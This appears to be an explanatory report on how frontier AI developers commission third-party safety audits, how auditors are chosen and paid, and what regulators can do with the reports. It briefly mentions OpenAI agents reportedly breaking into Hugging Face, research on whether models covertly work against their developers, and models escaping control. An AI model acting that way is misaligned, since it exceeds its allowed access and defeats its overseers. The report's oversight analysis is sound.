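# Third-party audit reports from AI developers and how regulators review them

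## How an audit report reaches a regulator

In a third-party audit report, an outside examiner describes whether an AI developer follows the law and its own safety rules. Accountants have written similar reports on company finances for generations, but the practice is new in AI. Illinois became the first US state to require such reports when its governor signed a law in July 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). The requirement takes effect in 2028. If a law requires the report to be sent to a government office, the office may simply file it or use it to open its own inquiry.

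### From the auditor to the office

In a mandatory audit, an AI developer hires an auditor, who examines the company's records and writes a report. The report reaches the government through the developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted version and send that version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill with a faster route for emergencies. Evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

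Regulators may be less well informed than some other readers of an audit report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, would give the full text to the company's board and executives, but to regulators only "in some cases". Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted copy. Illinois's two offices are in this last group, at least at first, because they receive the same copy that the developer posts publicly on its website.

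Insurers have reason to read audit reports because they must decide what to charge for covering an AI company, and investors because they want to know about problems that may lead to a lawsuit. Courts may read them too. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under SB 813, a California law of September 2026, whether a company underwent an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, when somebody sues over harm from its model.

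### Which companies and which risks

The state laws apply to only a few companies. The California and Illinois acts define a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that threshold. The heavier duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

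A large developer must have a frontier AI framework, its own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must address and leaves most of the content to the company. An auditor who checks a developer against its framework is therefore applying rules that the developer wrote.

These acts define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the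 control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and losses from a fall in a company's share price.

The threshold excludes many harms. A chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself, for example, falls far below it. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also examine such cases, addiction to AI, and the theft of user data, so their proposed audit would cover far more than the one Illinois requires.

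### What makes it an audit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its staff will test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, and will hold back any model that scores above a stated limit. That promise could lead to several kinds of document, and people sometimes call all of them audits.

In a model evaluation, testers question the model and record its score. In a company's report on itself, the developer states that it ran the test and that the model stayed under the limit. In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to enter the company and read the test records. In an audit, an outside firm examines the company instead, checking whether staff tested every model before release and whether managers respected the limit.

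Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They give two reasons for going beyond model evaluations and self-reporting. First, much of the risk lies in how a company works, for instance in how it uses a powerful model that it never releases, and testing one model will not detect that. Second, companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Current practice falls short of the definition. When developers do let outsiders see non-public material, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what is published.

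Audits also differ in what they check. In the weapons example, an auditor checking compliance would find out whether staff ran the test and managers obeyed the limit. An auditor assessing adequacy would judge whether the test was hard enough and the limit low enough to keep people safe. A developer could pass its compliance audit every year with a test that no model would ever fail. Illinois requires a compliance audit. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to measure companies against industry best practice, which is closer to assessing adequacy, but they say the standards for this work are still at an early stage. An office that receives a clean compliance report therefore has evidence that the company followed the rules, but only very weak evidence that the rules are good.

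### What an office can do with a report

Suppose the same developer's auditor reports that staff tested every new model and that no score passed the limit. The office can respond in seven ways, listed here from least to most demanding.

1. Store it. The office logs the date and keeps the copy, and can later prove what the company filed.
2. Check that it is complete. A clerk compares the report with the list of parts that the law prescribes and notices, for example, that the lead auditor has not signed. This takes no knowledge of AI.
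3. Do a desk review. A reviewer reads the report against a list of requirements without looking at the auditor's files. An alert one might see that the report covers four models when the company released five, or that a firm conclusion rests on interviews alone.
4. Inspect the working papers, which are the auditor's records of the tests done and the evidence seen. Here a reviewer can find out whether the auditor read the test logs or took a manager's word for them.
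5. Re-perform tests. The office repeats some of the auditor's tests to see whether the results hold. With AI this can mean running the model again, which takes access to the model, computing power and people who know how to test it.
6. Require correction. The office tells the developer to run the missing test by a certain date, or tells the auditor to redo poor work, and then checks that it happened.
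7. Penalise. The office fines the developer, asks a court to do so, or strikes the auditor off a register.

An office can skip some of these steps. If a company files nothing, the missing report is enough evidence for a fine. Proving that a filed report is false is much harder, because someone has to examine the working papers or an employee has to come forward. Different parties can also be penalized. Another California law of September 2026, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors, and the state agency that runs it may investigate them, remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

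Almost any office can manage the first two steps, but a useful desk review needs a reader who knows what a good test looks like. Reviewing working papers also requires legal access, because the auditor or the developer may refuse to hand them over, and secure rooms, because notes on how a model answered questions about pathogens are themselves dangerous. The rest of this report calls this combination of staff, expertise, money, legal access and secure facilities "reviewing capacity".

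### Three filing arrangements

Laws combine these steps in three main ways. Under *production on request*, the company keeps the report and shows it to an office only when the office asks. Under *receipt-only filing*, the company must send the report, but the office has no duty to examine it, so the law guarantees only the first step on the list. Under *active review*, the office examines the report, may test the work behind it, and follows up on what it finds. This process starts with the desk review and can lead to a penalty.

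These labels describe what a law requires, but officials may review reports more or less thoroughly than that. An official may read every report filed under a receipt-only rule, while an office with a duty to review may do it badly. Production on request can also lead to more scrutiny than receipt-only filing, because an office that asks for a particular report after an accident will presumably read it, whereas filed reports can go unread. However, filing puts a dated copy outside the company's control and lets the office read it without alerting the company.

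Some audit reports don't have to go to any government agency. According to the digest of AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the audited company. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the White House's voluntary September 2026 accord with AI companies sends auditors' reports to a committee of each company's board and designates no federal agency to supervise.

### California's SB 53

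SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is California's main law on frontier developers. Enacted in September 2025, it does not require an audit but contains two different filing arrangements. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it at least once a year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company's internal use of its own models, and its approach to using third parties to assess risk. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part, though the act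 does not require their involvement.

Developers send two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. The other is a report of any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, due within 15 days of discovery. (If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.) The act requires the office to review the incident reports but not the summaries. Incident reports therefore get at least the beginnings of active review, while the office only has to receive the summaries, even though they may be the state's only information about models that the public has never seen.

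The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. An early version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped the requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Without required audits, the attorney general has to learn of failures from the company's own publications, incident reports and whistleblowers, whom the act protects from retaliation.

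The two laws of September 2026 did not fill that gap. Mondaq describes them as rules about who may audit, with no duty on developers to commission an audit. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California now requires outside audits in one related area, the safety of children who use companion chatbots. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations, which are not law, for compulsory independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

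### Where things stand in December 2026

The newest development is a voluntary White House accord. Its six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends in early January 2027. New York has a frontier law similar to California's, and a proposed audit requirement was dropped there, as in California, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

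| Jurisdiction or agreement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly compliance audits from 2028; developers send a redacted report to two state offices |
| California | SB 53 requires published frameworks and confidential risk summaries, but no audit |
| New York | Transparency and incident-reporting law without an audit duty |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits, still pending |
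| White House accord | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December; not legally binding |
| European Union | Yearly outside audits for the largest online platforms; a separate system of reports to the European Commission's AI Office for the most powerful AI models |

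## How auditors are chosen, paid and approved

Every audit report begins with a contract between a developer and an auditor, and that contract largely determines what a regulator can later learn from the report. Developers nearly always choose and pay their auditors. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and the White House reached an accord with six companies later that month, but neither the laws nor the accord changes this arrangement.

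### Why developers order audits

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Elsewhere in the United States, frontier developers can choose whether to commission an audit of their catastrophic risks.

Some companies agree to outside evaluation under pressure. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer, and California sued over the incident the same week OpenAI announced the agreements. OpenAI said the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord. Anthropic's plan came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September he argued for slowing AI development and offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company so that others could verify a slowdown.

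Fear of lawsuits is another reason to have an audit, though a weaker one than it might have been, because California's legislators reduced the legal protection an audit would offer. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified its model. A later version offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit is merely relevant evidence. The lawyers writing for Mondaq still think an audit may give a company some protection, and they advise developers to decide deliberately whether to have one and document the decision. They also advise investors to question AI companies that have no audit record.

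Business customers can have the same effect. Software suppliers already commission SOC 2 reports on their security controls because large clients want to see them. SB 813 lets California accept earlier audits of this kind if they meet its requirements, so a developer may be able to use the same audit for its customers and for the state.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control in each company:

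1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

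The third layer goes beyond a compliance audit because the auditor must judge whether controls work, as well as whether they exist. However, each company still designs its own controls, and the auditor's report goes no further than the board.

At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed on the year-end date for hiring auditors and on some later dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, under which each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Auditors hired at the end of December will have worked for about a month by then, and in the first weeks they will have no minimum standards to audit against.

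In a listed American company, a board committee hires the financial auditor and sets the fee, so the managers whose accounts are being audited don't make either decision. The AI companies could do the same, but so far they have promised only that their committees will oversee the auditors and receive their reports.

The participants disagree about how much the accord settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised self-policing. His adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws.

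### From choosing a firm to signing a contract

A developer first decides what it wants audited, which often determines which firm it hires. OpenAI split its November work among several organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI, analysing models during training to help debug them.

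These jobs are useful, but as OpenAI describes them, none is a compliance audit of the whole company. Four evaluators could finish their work without anyone checking whether managers followed the company's framework when they released a model.

The contract then sets the terms of access. OpenAI promises its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training. It also promises conversations with the staff responsible, which may matter most. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

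A fixed fee also limits the scope of an audit, because it covers only so many hours. An auditor who has agreed to a low price may interview three managers when ten would have been better, and the report may look much the same. Most of the contracts are secret, so outsiders usually can't tell how much work the fee covered.

### The trouble with paying one's own examiner

An auditor who writes a harsh report may not get another contract from the developer. That risk alone can affect how she words a finding, or whether she spends another week on a test log that looks odd. The developer can also look for a lenient firm from the start.

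Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR is a nonprofit, which suggests that the pressure doesn't come only from money. An evaluator that loses access to a company's models can no longer study them, however it is funded.

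Two Washington organisations made related criticisms that same autumn. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This could happen, for example, if a lenient audit later helped a developer in court.

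Concern for their reputation gives auditors a reason to be strict. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations on every set of accounts they sign, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen collapsed only after Enron's accounting problems had become public. A developer with poor safeguards may go years without a visible disaster, and its auditor's reputation will not suffer during that time.

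### California's register: AB 1405

California's two laws address parts of this problem. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition presumably excludes testing a model for scientific interest.

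To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, a description of its services in 500 words or fewer, and its standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. The act sets no qualifying test for registration, but the agency may add professional standards by regulation. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

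The rules on independence are more demanding. According to the enacted text that CalMatters reproduces, a registered auditor:

- may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, although a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie;
- may not evaluate its own work, including any system that it materially helped to design, build or run;
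- may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- may not let its staff seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

The last rule was stronger in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets auditors apply for a job there within days of finishing, so an auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to be lenient. The ban on self-review could affect firms such as Goodfire, because a firm that helps debug a model might be ineligible to audit it later.

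AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to include the audit's scope, the results with supporting documentation, suggested fixes where appropriate, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols, so far as they fall within the audit. The auditor must also disclose what they failed to assess and where they lacked access or evidence. This should make it harder for a developer to withhold access or evidence unnoticed, at least if someone outside the company reads the report.

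Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. If someone reports an auditor for misconduct, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. This could include working papers, but the agency can get them only after such a report. The act protects auditors' employees who make one.

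### State-designated auditors: SB 813

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to the same agency to become an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must write the criteria, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

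The law lets an IVO accept a fee from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An IVO therefore can't charge more for a favourable result, but it may still worry about being hired again, which is the incentive Saurous described. An earlier draft would also have excluded any organisation with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The final criteria mention only operational and management dependence, along with a general requirement that financial relationships must not affect the IVO's judgment. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer might therefore still qualify.

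The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and the grounds it must consider include material misrepresentations in audit reports. The agency may find these hard to spot, since nobody has to send it the reports. Each year, an IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a document about itself, with summaries of its standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding, and changes to the information in its application. The IVO may redact this document to protect trade secrets or security.

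### The executive order and the November proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, nine days after the two laws. It directs the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for more than a year.

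The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on stronger measures. One was to place IVOs in the offices of all large frontier developers for periodic audits. Another was to have developers' filed frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments checked to standards that an IVO considers adequate.

The resulting recommendations go well beyond the September laws. According to the Governor of California, the state would set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations are not yet binding. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming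 governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

Neither of the two September laws sends audit reports to the state, and nor does the executive order. Only the November proposals would.

| Source of the rule | What the auditor hands over | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | The audit report | The audited company |
| SB 813 | A yearly account of the IVO's own methods, governance and funding | The Government Operations Agency and the Legislature |
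| White House accord | Reports on whether controls work | A committee of the company's board |
| California's November proposals (not law) | Unredacted findings | State regulators |

### Stronger remedies

Several remedies go further than either California law now requires. One is rotation, which requires a company to change its auditor, or the auditor to change its team, after a certain number of years. The partner who leads the audit of a listed American company must already step aside after five years. Rotation limits how friendly the two sides can become, and a new auditor may notice what the last one let pass. However, each new auditor has to learn a complicated company from the beginning.

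A state that licenses auditors can also revoke their licences, and the November proposals would let California do so when an auditor lacks independence or expertise. Virginia's HB 797, a 2026 measure, directed the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing for IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. Proposals in Congress and New York also involve government approval of auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but a developer could still hire whichever competent firm it expects to be most lenient.

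If a public body assigns auditors to companies, an auditor gains nothing by pleasing the company. California's experts recommended that the state consider this. Assignment works best with pooled fees, where companies pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, because a company that still negotiates the bill keeps some influence over the auditor. Researchers tested assignment combined with pooled fees on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. California's experts also suggested a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, and would not change how auditors are paid.

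### Auditors who work inside the company

Amodei's offer would give evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, subject to some redactions. OpenAI has also said that "embedded engagements" will follow its first assessments. Embedded evaluators could watch managers make decisions, including those about models the company never releases, while an auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct those decisions from records.

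The objection to embedding auditors in a company is that they make friends there. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge and a desk, enjoying staff drinks on Friday, and then finding it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk seems real, but Chiodo also wants auditors to spend their time with people, so any worthwhile audit will involve some closeness. Regular rotation would help, as would having an employer outside the company decide each auditor's pay and next posting. In its order, California considered embedding only for organisations that the state has designated, so someone other than the developer would at least have the power to remove them.

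### Who can do the work

Few organisations can do these audits. Besides the four that OpenAI hired, the obvious candidates are accounting firms, which AB 1405 anticipates. Their staff know how to sample records, document evidence and say no to a client, and they could probably check whether a developer followed its written procedures. Judging the quality of a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons requires different expertise. Groups like METR and Apollo Research have more of it, but they usually study models rather than check whether managers followed a policy, so a full audit may need both kinds of organisation.

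Chiodo goes further, arguing that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, and that any role without a counterpart goes unaudited. Developers want to hire the same specialists, and people with this expertise already move between organizations in the field. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists 13 writers and five advisers, of whom one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. In a field this small, strict cooling-off rules would disqualify many of the best candidates.

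Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails, so new auditors have no settled method to learn. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few such standards exist for frontier models. The six signatories of the accord have nonetheless promised to have an auditor each by the end of December, and they may approach the same few firms.

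### Should developers choose?

The shortage is the best argument for letting developers choose. Singer and colleagues point out that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Developers are likely to know which evaluators can do a particular job, while a state agency that has never commissioned a model evaluation might choose the wrong firm. Developers also have good reason to care who sees their code and their most dangerous test results, since a careless auditor could leak either. Much of the access auditors get today is voluntary, and OpenAI might have offered its assessors less if a government had selected them. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, so there is some value in companies and evaluators trying different ways.

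These points justify giving developers a say, but not the final word. A company could be allowed to veto an auditor on security grounds, for stated reasons, without being allowed to pick the friendliest. Having a public body assign auditors would not have to make them worse. There are so few capable firms that the body would probably send many of the same people, who would then depend on it for their next job and not on the company. The harder objection is that whoever assigns auditors has to be able to tell good work from bad, or it will keep sending weak ones. California's agency will only start to build that knowledge when it writes its criteria in 2027. Until some office has it, a reasonable second best would be to let developers choose their auditors but have them disclose the contract, the fee and the limits of the work. Neither the accord nor California's laws require developers to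 disclose the contract or the fee.

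## What the auditor examines and reports

After signing the contract, an auditor has to turn the developer's promises into questions that can be answered with evidence. The auditor decides what counts as keeping each promise, gets access to the evidence, tests whether the company's controls exist and work, judges any failures, and writes an opinion. An audit of how a charity spent a grant follows much the same steps.

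Alder, an invented developer, says in its frontier AI framework that it "will assess the risks of a new model before extensive internal use". This promise matters because developers use new models on their own code and experiments before releasing them to the public, and a model that misbehaves then can do damage before any customer has used it.

### Settling the criteria

The auditor can't test Alder's sentence on its own because it doesn't define extensive use or specify what an assessment must contain. Alder's staff manual defines extensive use as use by more than 100 employees and calls for a written assessment signed by the head of safety. With these details, the auditor can check whether, for each model that more than 100 employees used, the head of safety signed an assessment before the 101st employee got access.

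Without the manual, the auditor and Alder would have to agree on a threshold, and Alder would have an incentive to suggest a high one. If the threshold were 500 employees, most of its models might never be audited. The auditor should therefore state in the report which threshold she used, so that an official can see whether it was lenient.

### Getting access

For this promise she would want four kinds of evidence:

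- documents, such as the manual, the signed assessments and the minutes of meetings where managers approved a model;
- conversations with the staff who wrote the assessments and with early users of the models;
- systems, above all the logs of who used which model and when;
- the models themselves, so that she can repeat a test on which an assessment relies.

Usage logs are the most important evidence of whether the assessments were done on time, because an automatic log is harder to fake than the date on a document. The auditor needs access to the models only if she also wants to judge the quality of the assessments.

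Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors' access should depend on the scope of the audit and how much confidence readers want from it. They suggest that a company show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise what it can't hand over. Some developers already give outside evaluators fairly extensive access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

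### Testing whether the controls exist and work

The auditor starts with the list of models, because a company could pass almost any audit by leaving problematic models off it. Alder's register lists 12 new models in internal use during the year, but its computing cluster's logs show 13. A research team had trained the extra one and never registered it. It had only six users, so Alder broke no promise, but the auditor now knows the register is unreliable and works from the logs instead.

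Eight of the 13 models passed 100 users, few enough for the auditor to check them all. The head of safety signed on time for seven. For the eighth, the 101st employee got access on 3 March, but the head of safety didn't sign until 21 March, when 160 employees were using the model.

She then turns to the control that should have prevented this, software that blocks the 101st user until an assessment is on file. She confirms that it exists in a few minutes by requesting access to a model without an assessment, and the software blocks her request. To check that it worked all year, she randomly picks 60 of the roughly 3,000 access grants Alder made. If 5% of all grants were faulty, a sample of 60 would miss every faulty one less than 5% of the time (0.95^60 is about 0.046), so a clean sample would be fair evidence that the true fault rate was below 5%.

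In two of the 60 cases in her sample, an administrator had overridden the block with no recorded approval. From the sample alone, the true rate of such overrides could plausibly be as high as one in ten. Both cases concern the eighth model, so instead of relying on the sample, she searches the logs for every override that year. She finds 60, all for that model.

Sampling of this kind suits routine transactions, where a few errors do little harm. It protects less well against catastrophic risks, because the only bypass that matters may involve a single dangerous model, and a random sample will probably miss it. That is a good reason to check every high-risk case and sample the rest.

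### Judging the deviation and writing the opinion

To judge how serious the failure was, the auditor considers not only the 18-day delay but also why it happened, who knew, and what the late assessment found. Alder's managers say the delay was an oversight in a busy month. But in an email of 5 March, a safety researcher asked them to withdraw the model until the assessment was finished, and a manager refused. The assessment eventually found no dangerous abilities, which is reassuring about the model, but nobody at Alder knew that when the manager refused.

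Before finishing, the auditor shows Alder her draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without influencing the conclusions. Alder might point out, say, that ten of the 160 users were test accounts. The passage in the final report could then read:

> Alder promises a risk assessment before extensive internal use, which its manual defines as use by more than 100 employees. Eight models reached that level. For one of them, Alder completed the assessment 18 days late. An administrator had overridden the access control, and a manager who knew the assessment was missing let use continue. Except for this matter, Alder kept the commitment in all material respects.

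A more accommodating auditor might write that she "identified an opportunity to improve the timeliness of risk documentation". Both versions are true. An official doing a desk review would probably follow up on the first but not the second, and would need the working papers to see that both describe the same event.

Accountants call an "except for" conclusion a qualified opinion. They can also give a clean opinion, an adverse one when the failures are too widespread for an exception, or a disclaimer when they can't get enough evidence to form a view. Auditors of AI developers may have to issue disclaimers fairly often, because much of their access depends on the company's goodwill. Illinois has its own list of what a report must contain.

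### Vague promises and clean opinions

If Alder had no manual and had promised only to assess risks "as appropriate" before "significant" internal use, the same events would produce a clean report. Alder could argue that use became significant on 22 March, or that an informal chat in February was the appropriate assessment, and the auditor would have no standard for rejecting either argument.

This gives developers a perverse incentive to write vague frameworks. A company with a vague framework can receive clean opinions for years because it has set no number or deadline that an auditor could find it had missed. After one bad audit, Alder's lawyers may well advise it to delete its number. California requires developers to publish a justification for material changes to a framework, which provides some protection, but not where the framework was vague from the start or the precise number was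 in an unpublished internal manual.

An opinion that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework is also much weaker than a statement that its models are safe. "Substantially" leaves room for failures that the auditor considers minor. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for what counts as minor, often a few percent of profit, but there is no agreed equivalent for failing to assess a model. "Complied" refers only to the company's own rules, which may be too lax.

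A company can also fail to comply without causing harm, as happened with the late assessment in the example. A compliance failure is useful mainly as evidence of how a company behaves under pressure, and a regulator that treats it as a measure of danger will sometimes overreact.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat the finding as lapsed once those conditions are no longer met. They also propose combining occasional deep assessments of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. A regulator relying on a yearly report might not know that some of its findings had lapsed.

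### Which standards exist

Auditors can draw on existing standards. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers assurance work on matters other than past financial statements, and American accountants have similar attestation standards. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must first decide whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are relevant, complete, neutral and understandable. An auditor who applied this test strictly might decline to give an opinion on a framework that repeatedly uses vague phrases such as "as appropriate".

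ISAE 3000 also defines two levels of assurance, which a hurried official could easily confuse. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor states positively that the company complied. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the company didn't comply.

Two more standards deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. They help an auditor check, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibilities and reviews its risks, but neither specifies how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen or what result should stop a release.

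General auditing practice is well covered, but the parts specific to frontier models mostly aren't. There is no agreement on which dangerous-capability tests to use, what limits to set on the scores, what counts as a material deviation, or how much access auditors need at minimum. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

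### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

**AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Alder, she might read the eight assessments and test one of the models, and would assume that the documents are genuine and the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

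At **AAL-2**, the auditor needs more non-public information, examines the company as a whole, and relies less on what managers tell her. Comparing Alder's register with its computing logs is AAL-2 work, although she still assumes that the logs have not been falsified. AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

At **AAL-3**, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions and covers the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. For instance, the auditor might collect logs directly from the machines rather than through staff. Brundage and colleagues think this level is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and want companies to pilot it with auditors and governments.

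**AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out material deception by the company. She could no longer assume good faith anywhere, and would need a way to show that Alder had no fourteenth model on a hidden cluster. This isn't feasible yet either.

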